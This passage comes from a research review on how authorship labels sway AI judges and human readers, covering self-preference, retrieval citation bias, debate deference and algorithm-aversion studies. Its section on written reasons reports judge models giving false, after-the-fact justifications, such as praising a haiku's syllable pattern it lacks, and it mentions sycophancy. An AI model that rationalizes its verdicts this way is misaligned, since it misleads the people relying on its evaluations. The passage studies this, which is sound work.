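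For his second study, Popov had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write ten academic texts, ten essays for a general audience and ten reports from the same briefs. Each of the three judges scored each of the 90 texts 12 times under each of eight file names, giving 25,920 scores. Each file name identified the author as one of the three AI models or one of three people, or gave no author.

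To measure how a judge's scores change when the text comes from its own company, Popov first predicted the scores those texts should receive. The prediction combined how harshly the judge scores in general with how well the writer's texts score in general, both estimated from the six combinations in which judge and writer came from different companies. The own-text effect is the actual score minus this prediction, measured with a neutral file name. The table compares it with two label effects, in points out of 10.

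| Judge | Own text, neutral name | AI names minus human names | Own name minus rivals' names, on own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | −0.12 | +0.02 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | −0.13 | +0.16 |

In this experiment, the true source affected scores more than the stated one. The own-text effect was about two to four times as large as the penalty for an AI name, although Claude's was negative, meaning it scored its own texts lower. With only three companies, the own-text estimates could be skewed if one judge scored one rival's texts unusually high. The AI-name penalty was more uniform, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scoring texts under AI names lower on all 30 briefs and Claude doing so on 26.

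Popov's results differ from those of Chae and colleagues because Popov's design gave the true source much more opportunity to affect the scores. Popov's judges read whole texts in each model's own words, and the only label was a hint in a file name. Chae and colleagues removed the models' wording, matched the sets on quality and put the stated source in the first sentence of the prompt. Neither result shows whether the true source or the label generally has the larger effect.

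Claude also scored Popov's own texts slightly higher when they carried AI names, but in the other study it scored AI-written texts lower when they did. The comparison names also differed between the studies, so the reversal can't be attributed specifically to the texts or to the names.

### How an average can hide a label effect

The average of −0.10 for Claude's own name in the first study conceals much larger effects on the individual texts:

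| Text | Claude's name minus rivals' names (points) |
|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Book extract | −0.56 |
| Article on Welsh chess | −0.49 |
| Exam answer in economics | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.10 |

Claude scored each text 152 times under each name, with standard errors of 0.03 points or less, so these are not random fluctuations. The same name reliably raised one text's score and lowered the others', and the effects mostly canceled out.

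Popov separates a persistent part of the label effect from a document-specific part. If b_l is the average effect of label l on all documents, and c_dl is its additional effect on document d, then the persistent share of the variation is:

persistent share = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(c))

For Claude in the first study, the standard deviation was 0.11 points for b and 0.22 for c. The share is therefore 0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²) = 0.20, or 19% using the unrounded values. Four texts are too few to estimate this well, and the 95% interval ran from 10% to 88%. The second study, with 90 texts, gave 18% for Claude (13% to 26%), so more than four-fifths of the label-related variation in its scores depended on the document. The share was 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon.

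An audit that reported only averages would probably show that labels have a negligible effect on Claude's scores, even though individual writers gained or lost half a point or more. Scoring the same document repeatedly would not correct this, because the label shifts that document's score by the same amount each time.

The label effect can also depend on how the document reaches the model. In the main experiment, Popov sent the file name and text together in the prompt, and Claude's name raised the exam answer's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 (+0.69). When he ran a similar test through Anthropic's software, the score was 5.57 with a neutral name and 5.58 with Claude's (+0.01). When the model opened the text as an uploaded file, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49 (−0.28). This exploratory check covered only one text and one model, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one system may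 not carry over to another.

### Authorship tags on retrieved documents

A label can also affect which sources a model credits. Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) attached tags such as "[Human]" and "[LLM]" to the documents. It tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are now old models.

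For each question, a model received ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. The AI-written documents were Llama 3 paraphrases that kept the original content. In the most useful test, the ten documents were either all human-written or all AI-written, and the answer document was tagged as human-written or AI-written while the other nine had the opposite tag. The table shows how often each model cited the answer document, in percent, for 500 questions people had typed into Google.

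| Model | Original, human tag | Original, AI tag | Paraphrase, human tag | Paraphrase, AI tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 66.8 |

All three models cited the answer document more often when it carried the human tag, whether or not a person had written it. Changing the tags moved the citation rate by an average of 6.0 points, while changing the true source under the same tags moved it by 2.1. However, the paraphrases stayed close to the originals, so the true source had little chance to affect the rate. On a second set of 500 questions, the tags moved the rate by 5 to 15 points.

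The tags changed which documents the models cited much more than they changed the models' answers. In the comparisons above, the share of correct answers changed by no more than 2.4 points, and it was sometimes higher with the AI tag. A website could therefore lose citations because of an AI tag even though its information was just as useful.

Because both tags changed together, these comparisons can't separate a bonus for the human tag from a penalty for the AI tag. When all ten documents carried the same tag, Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent pattern, which suggests the contrast between tags mattered more than either tag alone. Their prompt also told the models that people had written some documents and a language model had generated others, which may have made authorship seem relevant. The preference didn't depend on the exact word "Human", since all three models still favored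 the documents credited to people when the researchers used random personal names instead.

### What hiding the labels removes, and what it leaves

The obvious remedy is to remove the labels. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using multi-agent debates in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The prompt normally marks which earlier answer was the model's own and which came from a peer.

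Choi and colleagues studied debates between copies of the same model, where there was no reason, on average, to trust one copy's answer over the other's. When Qwen2.5 32B disagreed with its peer on medical questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels showing which answer was its own, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels shifted the model toward its peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations. Self-labels raised most scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but in these debates models tended to defer to the other answer.

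Removing the labels also improved the debates. Qwen2.5 32B switched from correct answers to wrong ones 64.3% less often, but it also switched from wrong answers to correct ones 14.9% less often, since deferring to a peer had sometimes been useful.

A judge can't react to a label it never sees, so hiding labels removes their effects on individual documents as well as their average effect. But a system has to hide every label. An evaluation that leaves out the author's name may still include a file name, and the text may mention who wrote it. Popov suggests scrambling the metadata, but notes that watermarks and characteristic AI phrasing are harder to remove.

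Hiding labels does not remove a judge's reaction to the text. The own-text effects of +0.34, −0.28 and +0.55 points in Popov's second study all appeared under a neutral file name. In Mahbub and Feng's unlabeled comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was better only 66% of the time. Disguising the style helped with code, as it had with prose. When the researchers rewrote a judge's programs in a different style without changing what the programs did, the judge recognized its own work less often and chose the correct program more often. But disguising the style cannot remove a judge's preference for answers it agrees with.

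Popov also suggests averaging the scores of several models. This dilutes a judge's reaction to its own writing, because only one judge on the panel has that reaction to any given text. Hiding the names would have removed the AI-name penalty in his second study, but averaging would not have, because all three judges applied a penalty of about the same size. If all the judges prefer AI-style prose, as they did for product descriptions, neither method will remove the effect of that preference on the scores.

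## Why does a label change a model's judgment of the same words?

Nobody knows for certain why language models react to source labels, but four explanations fit at least some of the results. A model may have learned the reaction from human writing about AI, or from later training on human preferences. It may use the label as evidence of quality, or give the answer the experimenter seems to expect. More than one explanation can be true. For example, a model might learn from human writing that AI prose is poor, and then treat an AI label as evidence that a text is poor.

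### What each explanation predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that the term "AI" often appears there alongside criticism and correction, so an AI label makes critical words more likely to follow. If so, a model should show the label effect as soon as pretraining ends. The effect should also depend on what people write about AI in each field, so an AI label might lower a model's rating of a poem but raise its rating of a tax calculation.

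After pretraining, models usually go through preference training, in which they learn from people's choices between possible answers. Haverals and Martin argue that this teaches a model to treat human judgment as the standard, and so to defer to human authors. Sun and colleagues suggest more cautiously that people who rely on labels may pass the habit on to models. If either explanation is right, the label effect should grow during preference training. But it's unclear how the habit would get into the training data. Raters usually compare two answers from a model and see no authorship labels, so their choices can't directly reward a preference for human labels. A model can also learn to write answers people like without learning to favor text written by people.

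If the judge uses the label as evidence, the label should matter less when the judge can assess quality directly, and more when the label is more informative about the quality being judged. An AI label could even raise a score if the judge associates AI with better work on that task.

The idea that a model gives the expected answer comes from psychology, where participants sometimes guess a study's purpose and behave accordingly. A prompt that puts "AI-generated" above one passage and "human-written" above another looks like such a study. Models also tend to echo a user's apparent views, which researchers call sycophancy. If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest when the labels are conspicuous and contrasting, and it should change if the prompt hints at a different hypothesis.

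### The label as evidence, in numbers

Suppose a judge reads a text and would give it 7 out of 10 on that reading alone. The reading is imperfect, so the judge also considers what it would have expected before reading, which is called a prior. A weighted average combines the two:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × prior

Let the weight w be 0.8, and let the judge expect a 6 from a human author and a 4 from an AI. The same text then gets two different scores:

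- with a human label, 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8
- with an AI label, 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4

The label effect is the weight on the prior times the difference between the priors, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

The best weight depends on how reliable the reading is. If quality and reading errors both follow normal distributions,

w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is how much quality varies among texts with the same label and e is the typical error of a reading. With s = 2 and e = 1, w is 4/5, the 0.8 used above. If the judge can check the text against a clear rule and its error falls to 0.5, w rises to 0.94 and the label effect shrinks to 0.12. If the text is a difficult poem and the error doubles to 2, w falls to 0.5 and the label effect grows to 1.0.

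A judge that works this way is not necessarily biased. If AI texts were two points worse on average, using the label would make the judge's estimates more accurate. A label is evidence about a text when it predicts quality, so whether the judge is biased depends on whether the quality difference it assumes is correct. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a source label supplies a category but no evidence about the item itself.

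The judges' low expectations of AI writing often seem to be wrong by their own standards. All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested rated AI-written health answers above answers by human professionals when the labels were balanced. If their expectations had matched these ratings, an AI label would have raised the scores, but it lowered them. The low expectations must therefore come from somewhere other than the judges' own assessments of the answers, and human writing about AI is an obvious candidate.

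### A rule that a reader can check

One of the Queneau exercises, a lipogram, tests whether labels matter less when quality is easy to check. A lipogram avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Barbara Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The table shows how often models and people chose GPT-4's faulty version.

| | True labels | Swapped labels | Change (points) |
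|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 23 of 36 (63.9%) | +35.0 |
| People | 12 of 31 (38.7%) | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | −20.5 |

The models were much more lenient toward the rule-breaking text when it carried the human label, but people were less lenient. Haverals and Martin conclude that people held to the rule while the models relaxed it for a supposed human author.

These samples are small. The drop among people has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The models' rise is about three standard errors if all the answers are independent, but the answers came from 13 models that each judged the pair three times. If each model had given the same answer all three times, the rise would be less than two standard errors. Haverals and Martin also chose this exercise from among 30 as an illustration, and it widens the gap between models and people more than any other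 style.

The models' judgments shifted by 35 points, about as much as their average over all styles. The evidence account can still explain this result, because a rule only helps a judge that can check it. Language models read tokens rather than letters, and many are poor at tasks that involve single letters. GPT-4o Mini's written reason praised GPT-4's version for leaving out "e" throughout, missing the violations. A model that can't detect them has to rely on something else, such as the label.

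The evidence account also has slight trouble explaining the result for people, since it predicts a small shift toward the human label here, or none. A real shift toward the AI label would make sense if people expect a machine to follow a mechanical rule better than a writer does, but nobody asked them whether they expect this.

A better test would have each judge count the forbidden letters, or run a program to count them, before choosing. If the judge counted nine violations in a text and the human label still helped that text, the judge could hardly be using the label to make up for missing information. Nahar and colleagues found small label effects when models rated the logic of arguments, which is easier to check, and that result fits the prediction better.

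### Experts, humans, models and unknown sources

If labels work as evidence, labels that suggest higher quality should have larger effects. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) compared several labels on 100 pairs of answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts, so any label that credited a language model was false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which text in each pair was better, and did so again with the labels swapped.

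The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when it had the first label in the row rather than the second label.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert / unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human / unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human / LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM / unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

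Marioriyad and colleagues summarize this as a ranking, from highest to lowest, of expert, human, LLM and unknown. The top of the ranking is the least certain part because they tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, on factual answers and against "unknown", so no judge chose directly between an expert and an ordinary person. Many of the other shifts are a net change of only three to seven choices in 100, but all of them are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the labels had no effect.

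The "unknown" label may have ranked low partly because of its wording. The labels used "written" for a human or an expert, but "generated" for an LLM or an unknown source. A judge could take "generated by an unknown source" to mean an unknown machine.

A fixed bonus for each label also doesn't seem to explain all the shifts. If each label added a set amount, the gap between human and unknown would roughly equal the human-over-LLM gap plus the LLM-over-unknown gap. This holds for GPT-4o's verdicts on answers (7 points against 4 + 4), but for Gemini's verdicts on stories the sum is 27 points and the actual gap is only 6. Comparing "human" directly with "LLM" seems to have had an effect of its own, as the expected-answer account predicts, although 100 pairs are too few to be sure.

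#### Dates and other labels

Marioriyad and colleagues also labeled texts as written in 2025 or in 1950. GPT-4o favored the newer label by 30 points for factual answers and 16 for stories, and Gemini by 16 and 4. By contrast, the human label's advantage over the LLM label was larger for stories. The evidence account can explain both patterns. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, while a story's date is weak evidence of its quality. A story's quality is also harder to check than a fact, so the author's identity can matter more.

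Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. On stories, the advantage of the human label over the LLM label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Labels that gave the author's gender had effects between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction, so models do not react to just any fact about an author. This result fits the evidence account, because an author's gender is poor evidence of quality. It fits an explanation based on preference training equally well, because developers also train models not to discriminate by gender.

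Five of the six judges followed the earlier pattern and reacted more strongly to date labels on factual answers. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which favored the newer label by 71 points on stories, where a date should hardly matter.

### Reasons written after the choice

Judges rarely mention labels when they explain their choices. In *The Silent Judge*, the judges gave a short reason for every choice and never mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead. In the follow-up, no judge mentioned authorship labels in more than 2% of its reasons.

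If a model mentions a label in its reasons, that does not prove the label influenced its choice either. In the follow-up, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

Haverals and Martin studied written reasons on a larger scale, using data from their second experiment, where swapping the labels flipped 32.5% of 5,846 choices. They paired each reason written under true labels with its counterpart under swapped labels, sorted the arguments in both into six criteria, and recorded which passage each criterion favored. Two researchers tested this scheme on 98 pairs, and three language models then coded all the pairs without seeing the authorship labels. A criterion counted only if at least two of the three models agreed.

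| Criterion | Pairs where both reasons used it | Pairs where only one did | Changed sides when both used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a formal rule | 1,207 | 239 | 30.1% |
| Word choice and sound | 5,064 | 362 | about 30% |
| Fit with the genre | 2,900 | 1,138 | about 30% |
| Natural voice | 1,383 | 975 | about 25% |
| Originality | 267 | 738 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,075 | 1,490 | 9.0% |

When a criterion switched from favoring one passage to favoring the other, it switched to the passage labeled as human in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the criterion. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the invented word "astrohelicoptering" in Queneau's science fiction version as a sign of genuine imagination when the passage carried Queneau's name, and as an excess that distracted from the story when it carried an AI label.

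Some of the reasons the models gave were false. With the labels swapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a haiku by the model Mistral Nemo to one by Queneau, saying that it followed the five-seven-five syllable pattern more closely. Mistral Nemo's poem has four lines and does not follow the pattern, while Queneau's follows it exactly. With the true labels, Gemini had preferred Queneau's haiku and had not mentioned syllables.

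Haverals and Martin suggest that arguments about clarity and originality changed sides less often because they are more closely tied to the texts. In the table, these were also the two criteria that judges most often used in only one of their two reasons. A judge might praise clarity when it picks the clearer passage and leave clarity out when it picks the other, which would not count as changing sides. The low rates may therefore partly reflect omission rather than consistency. The coders also agreed less about when an argument concerned originality or natural voice, so the rates for those two criteria are less reliable.

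#### Why the reasons do not reveal the cause

The models wrote their reasons after their choices. A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so the written reasons can't have affected the choices. A model asked to explain why passage B is better will produce points in favor of B, whatever made it choose B.

The results are what we would expect if this were all that happened. At least one criterion changed sides in 96% of the pairs where the choice flipped, and in about 1% of the pairs where it stayed the same. The reasons follow the verdicts so closely that they add little information about what caused the verdicts. Haverals and Martin give the same warning, and present the reasons only as a record of how the bias appears in a model's stated reasoning.

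A judge might give its observations more weight if it writes them down first. Tapwal and colleagues tested this with five small open models, which compared summaries labeled as the work of a language model or of older software. The judges gave a verdict under false labels, then judged again under the true ones. In the ordinary format, 75% to 85% of the verdicts changed. When the judges first had to write notes with quotations, and then score the summaries using only those fixed notes, 5% to 22% changed.

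Under the evidence account, the notes help because they give more weight to the judge's own reading, but they may also help simply because the judge can no longer change them. The high rates in the ordinary format fit the expected-answer account too, since correcting a label after the verdict could easily suggest that the verdict needs correcting. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how precise the percentages are.

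### Where people look and what models attend to

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in how people and models process what they judge. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer by human professionals and one by GPT-4o, and showed both kinds under human and AI labels. Forty people, nearly all without medical backgrounds, each read 12 answers while a camera tracked their eyes. The participants rated each answer on items such as credibility, reliability and clarity, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 5.

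| True source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust by 0.11 points for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's. The true source had a larger effect, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 points higher than the professionals' when averaged over both labels. Participants saw the label "Human Professionals", which implies expertise as well as a human author, so some of the label's effect may come from respect for experts.

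Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated answers in the same design. Each gave higher trust scores to answers labeled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Each also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', whatever the label. The models rated one answer at a time, so they reacted to the label without seeing a contrasting one.

When text carried the study's meaningless placebo label, "[TAG]", the models' scores were closer to their scores under the human label than under the AI label. Most of the gap between the human and AI labels therefore seems to come from models lowering their scores for text labeled as AI-written rather than raising them for text labeled as human-written.

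#### Eye movements

People looked at the label more often when it named a human source, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the same pattern and adds that people looked at the rating questions less often under a human label. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that readers use a human label as a shortcut but check the content when the label names an AI. That fits the evidence account, in which a reader who trusts the source needs to examine the text less. However, eye movements can't show what people were thinking, and they could have looked at the answer more often out of suspicion or curiosity.

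#### Attention inside the models

When a language model produces a word, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it draws from each. Sun and colleagues measured these weights in the last layer of six open models at the moment each gave its rating. Because the label is much shorter than the answer, they compared the average weight per token:

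log ratio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The ratio was above zero for every model and label, so each label token received more attention than the average answer token. It was higher under the human label than under the AI label, and Sun and colleagues compare this difference to how people looked at the labels.

A label can receive more attention per token than the answer but much less attention in total. Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 2% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 20%. The label gets 0.2% per token and the answer 0.1%, so the log ratio is log 2 = 0.69. The answer as a whole still gets ten times as much attention as the label.

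The amount of attention a label receives is a poor guide to how much it changes the rating. The placebo label often drew the most attention of the three, yet scores under it stayed close to those under the human label. The AI label drew less attention than the human label but lowered the scores.

Sun and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about their ratings. A model assigns a probability p to each of the five possible ratings, and its uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero if one rating has all the probability and highest if all five are equally likely. It was higher under the AI label than under the human and placebo labels, which gave similar values. A conflict between a good answer and a label that suggests a bad one could raise entropy. But a lower average rating could also raise it, because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to spread.

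The researchers acknowledge that attention and entropy are only correlated with the label effect and do not establish its cause. They suggest removing label tokens or moving them within the prompt to see whether attention and trust scores change together. Even these experiments would show only how the label acts within the model, and a model could attend to the label under any of the four explanations.

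### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the two training explanations would be to measure the label effect in the same model before and after preference training. None of the experiments on source labels has done this, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* leaves the roles of pretraining and later tuning to future work. Sun and colleagues describe one of the Qwen models in their attention analysis as a base version, but the release they list had already received further training.

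Studies of other biases point to both pretraining and later tuning as sources. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compared pretrained models with versions tuned on instructions or human preferences, testing for biases known from human psychology, such as being swayed by an irrelevant extra option. The pretrained models showed little or no bias, and the tuned ones mostly showed significantly more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tuned different pretrained models on one another's instruction data and found that each largely kept the biases of its own pretraining. The two findings are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency that shows only once a model has learned to follow instructions. Neither study tested source labels, but the same methods could help show where the label effect comes from.

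To apply this method to labels, researchers would train each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of preference data. If the label effect depended mainly on the pretrained model, that would support the explanation based on human writing, whereas if it depended mainly on the preference data, preference training would be the more likely source. A purely pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, so researchers would have to infer its preference from the probability it assigns to each choice.

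Researchers could test the evidence account without training any models. They could first ask each judge how good it expects human and AI texts of a certain kind to be, then see whether the difference predicts the label effect for that kind of text. They could also use the trust questionnaire. A source label is some evidence of whether health advice is reliable but very little evidence of whether it is easy to read, so it should change the reliability ratings more. Sun and colleagues collected both kinds of rating but analyzed only the average.

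An experimenter could test the expected-answer account by telling some judges that the researchers expect AI labels to raise scores, and telling others that the researchers expect labels to lower them. If the label effect changed to match these hints, experiments with conspicuous labels would be weak evidence of how models treat AI-written work elsewhere.

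## How do people respond to AI authors and algorithmic advice?

Psychologists have studied how people respond to machines in two kinds of experiment. In advice experiments, a person predicts or estimates something, such as a stranger's weight, and can use an estimate from an algorithm. In authorship experiments, a person rates a text and is told, truthfully or not, that an AI wrote it. People often follow advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person, at least until they see the algorithm make mistakes. They tend to rate a text slightly lower when it is labeled as AI-written rather than human-written, but some experiments have found no reliable difference.

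The terms algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation come from the advice experiments and fit authorship less well. A person who ignores a more accurate algorithm when making a forecast makes a measurable error, but a reader who enjoys a story less after learning that an AI wrote it has not made an error in that sense. Forecasters mainly want accuracy, whereas readers may also care how much effort the author made or whether there was a human author at all. The early advice experiments also used statistical formulas rather than language models.

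### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of several past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

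One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate those predictions were. A second group saw how accurate the model's predictions were, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own next ten predictions or the model's would determine their cash bonus.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the task about students, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Among those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the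 four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. These are the averages from the first experiment:

| Practice stage | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no results | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Saw own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Saw the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Saw both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

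Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got about 2. The model did better than they did but fell further short of expectations. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would make a human error seem less likely to happen again.

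People who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in themselves, so these findings do not show a general dislike of algorithms.

### Identical advice under two names

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied how people treat an algorithm whose track record they have not seen. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate was the average of other people's estimates, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

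The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight on advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds, and then changes their estimate to 152. Their weight on advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45. If they change it to 149 instead, the weight is 0.30. In the experiment, the average weight was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for the same advice from other people.

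Two more experiments with identical advice gave similar results:

| Task | Participants | Algorithm label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Relying more on algorithmic advice helped people in the first task, because the advice was close to the true weight of 164 pounds. To be accurate, people should usually count another person's estimate about as much as their own (a weight of about 0.5), and they should give the average of hundreds of estimates more weight than that. Participants therefore relied too little on the advice under either label.

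Specialists did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 researchers recruited through personal requests and the email list of a society for the study of judgment. On average, these researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model only after seeing its results. Logg and colleagues also showed that some of the apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. They repeated the airline task with 403 people who saw no results, and 88% preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own.

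The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary study participants, whereas an algorithm might sound like the work of specialists with plenty of data. Some of the algorithm's advantage could therefore come from assumed expertise, which limits what the experiments show about humans and machines in general. Many authorship experiments have the opposite imbalance, because the human label names a professional.

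### Objective and subjective tasks

People may trust algorithms for some tasks and not others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarize six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they placed online advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. The table gives the percentage of viewers who clicked.

| | Human adviser | Algorithm |
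|---|---|---|
| Dating advice | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Financial advice | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The human adviser got about four times as many clicks as the algorithm for dating advice, but only slightly more for financial advice. Castelo and colleagues attribute this difference to how objective each task seems. People think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, so they expect a machine to do worse at tasks that seem to require emotion or intuition.

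To test this, the researchers asked participants to predict the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help, and described the same task in two ways. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the first description and 0.22 under the second. The gap nearly disappeared among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and recognize emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, another summary of the research, also reports that an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice drew more clicks when it presented objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner.

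Differences between the tasks may explain why the dating advertisements seem to contradict Logg and colleagues, whose participants gave an algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction. Those participants predicted one stranger's opinion of another as a number from 1 to 100, which may have made the task seem objective, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone who clicks on a dating advertisement is considering advice about their own life, and Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less when more is at stake. A click also measures interest in a service, not how far someone would follow its advice. The subject of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether people will accept an algorithm's advice unless one also knows how the task is presented and who bears the consequences.

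### Does the label add a human bonus or an AI penalty?

In authorship experiments, people often prefer the text with the human label. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* with rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell unlabeled human and AI texts apart, but they favored texts marked "Human Generated" over those marked "AI Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%. They still favored the "Human Generated" label when the researchers swapped the labels, so the texts themselves cannot have caused the preference.

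Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, compared the human label and the AI label each with no label. This can show whether the human label helps or the AI label hurts, which swapping the two labels cannot. GPT-4 and ten professionals from a leading consulting firm wrote short advertisements for products and appeals for good causes. Some of the texts were joint work, in which either a professional or GPT-4 wrote the final version after seeing the other's text.

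Each of the study's 1,203 participants rated ten texts, all produced in the same way. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 with no source mentioned, and the change when participants learned the true source.

| Who wrote the text | No source | Change with true source |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.93 | +0.09 |
| Human expert, after seeing an AI text | 4.95 | 0.00 |
| AI | 5.29 | −0.05 |
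| AI, after seeing a human text | 5.23 | +0.08 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. People who knew an expert had written a text were also willing to pay about 20% more for it. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor humans rather than dislike AI. The label reduced the AI texts' lead but did not reverse it.

The evidence for this distinction is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate for AI texts has a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to +0.06, so an AI penalty could be as large as the human bonus. The bonus is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.003 implies. Zhang and Gosline compared AI and human texts without labels, in groups of the same size, and that comparison gives an implied standard error of about 0.064. With that error, the bonus of 0.09 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The rise in willingness to pay narrowly passes the same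 rough check.

The bonus could also reflect respect for experts. To rule this out, Zhang and Gosline told another group that the texts came from top professionals, a leading AI or both, without saying who had written which. Satisfaction with the human texts fell from 4.93 to 4.80. But this test does not exclude the explanation, because readers who favor experts need to know which texts an expert wrote.

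#### What readers assume without a label

An effect can look like a bonus or a penalty depending on what people believe when they see no label. If they already assume a person wrote the text, they learn little from a human label and a lot from an AI label.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, where all raters were told that online workers had submitted the texts. Ratings did not change significantly when raters learned that a worker had written a text without AI, but fell when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft. By contrast, readers in the fallacy study covered earlier judged flawed arguments more favorably when they were attributed to a human and no less favorably when they were attributed to AI, so these readers may not have assumed a human author.

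### Experiments that found little or no penalty

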